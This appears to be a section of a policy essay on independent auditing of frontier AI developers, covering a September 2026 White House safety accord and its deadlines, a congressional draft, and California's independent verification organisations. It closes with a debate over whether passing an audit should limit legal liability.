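The accord of 29 September 2026 is faster and much vaguer than any of these laws. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The accord has four layers, similar to a bank's lines of defence. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an outsider check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee the other three layers. According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the outsider should assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".

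Trump called the accord morally binding. It creates no new regulatory requirements, Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), although the signatories acknowledged that laws might make sense later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

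The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee.

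Oddly, the companies will hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will apply. That could work well if the auditors spent January finding weaknesses in the draft standards, though they would then be applying rules they had helped to write. Auditors also have no deadline for finishing or publishing anything. The auditor's job has become less clear too. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditor is to "monitor model safety", which is a different task from checking whether a company's controls work.

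Desai, whose firm sells such examinations, made the main criticism of the accord in November, which is that it does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through examinations of very different quality. She wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria, and submit to independent quality review. The accord's wording does leave these terms undefined. Anthropic could probably meet the December deadline by naming either Accenture or METR, two examiners with little in common, and OpenAI could name any of the four assessors it signed in November.

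Nobody can compel the companies to do better. The task force that negotiated the deadlines has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). The best argument for the accord is that its first auditors should be at work a year before Illinois requires any. Their work may also show what such an audit can realistically cover, which would help whoever writes the next law.

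### Bills before Congress

Federal legislators have proposed something firmer in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a June discussion draft with a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. The draft also covers the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. Under the draft, The Next Web reported, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Licensing has real drawbacks, but without it a regulator has no licence to revoke, and Anthropic would be among the companies these evaluators examined. The high bar for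 blocking a model matters at least as much, because an evaluator could find that a developer had ignored its own safeguards and the release could still go ahead unless the government proved an imminent catastrophic risk.

The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. If a federal law displaced SB 315 without requiring an equivalent audit, it would remove the only compulsory audit of frontier developers in the United States before that audit had begun. Illinois can let developers follow a designated federal law instead of its own, but only if that law requires independent audits that are at least roughly as strict.

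### Independent verification organisations

An IVO is a private body that a government approves to examine AI systems. The idea resembles the "regulatory markets" that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2019. In their scheme, a government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them, and each company must hire one. The regulators compete to find better methods, and the government checks whether they achieve the outcomes. A private body can hire experts and change its tests faster than a legislature can amend a law, but it may compete for customers by being lenient.

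California adopted a voluntary version in September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor becomes an IVO and how it can lose that status. The agency must consider grounds for suspension that include failing to follow standards, misrepresentation in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and weak cybersecurity. This is the closest any American law has come to disciplining AI auditors for bad work. However, no developer has to hire an IVO, and an IVO that loses its designation may still find clients.

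An IVO may charge the company it examines, at market rates that do not depend on the result. It must also have "no operational or management dependence" on that company. A strict reading of this phrase could disqualify an evaluator who works in a developer's offices on the developer's equipment, as METR has done at Anthropic. Illinois allows developers to insist that auditors work on their premises. Doing so might count against an auditor in California, unless California's agency reads the phrase more narrowly.

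The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers may well expose each other's self-serving proposals, but they also share an interest in undemanding standards. The law names consumer and labour groups only among those the agency should consult "as appropriate".

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified for the California measures, explains in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that nobody may offer or conduct an AI audit in California without registering. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. If the register follows the same definition, researchers will still be able to repeat *Gender Shades* without registering. Virginia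 has taken a smaller step by directing a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for IVOs, which legislators could consider in early 2027.

### Whether approval should reduce liability

The most contested question about IVOs is what a developer should get for passing. An early version of SB 813 would have given a certified developer a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Under the final law, an audit that followed the state's standards is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Illinois offers no protection either, since its Act leaves every duty under other laws in place.

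Supporters of legal protection argue that because the examination is voluntary, a careful developer has little reason to pay for one if it can face the same lawsuit afterwards. The developer may even be worse off, because a victim's lawyer could use the auditor's warnings to show that it knew of the fault. A developer also cannot easily predict what a jury will consider reasonable care for a technology this new. With an approved standard, it would know in advance, which might matter most to small companies that could not survive one large lawsuit.

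The objection is that the threat of lawsuits gives developers a reason to take precautions that no standard mentions. Suppose a developer could spend $4 million on an extra safeguard that would cut the yearly chance of a $500 million accident from 2% to 1%. If the developer would have to pay for the whole accident, the safeguard saves it 0.01 × $500 million = $5 million a year on average, so it is worth buying. If an IVO's approval gives the developer full immunity, the safeguard saves it nothing. If approval only halves the victims' chance of winning, the saving falls to $2.5 million, and the developer will not buy the safeguard.

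Supporters can reply that this example assumes lawsuits work. A victim may struggle to prove which system caused the harm, or that a different design would have prevented it. If victims win only one case in ten, the safeguard saves the developer just $500,000 a year, so the developer would not buy it whether or not an IVO had approved the system. An IVO that made the safeguard a condition of approval would then prevent more accidents than the courts do.

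So the answer depends on whether IVOs will set demanding standards, and there are good reasons to doubt that they will at first. Developers would choose and pay the IVO, and legal immunity would make a lenient IVO more valuable to them. The tests are also immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. The Center's companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

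California's compromise seems the better choice for now. A developer that passed a serious examination can use that as evidence in court, and the victim can argue that the IVO tested an older version of the model or never looked for the fault that caused the harm. Judges and juries will sometimes decide wrongly, but lawyers on both sides will have a reason to examine how the IVO did its work. No inspector in California currently has that job.
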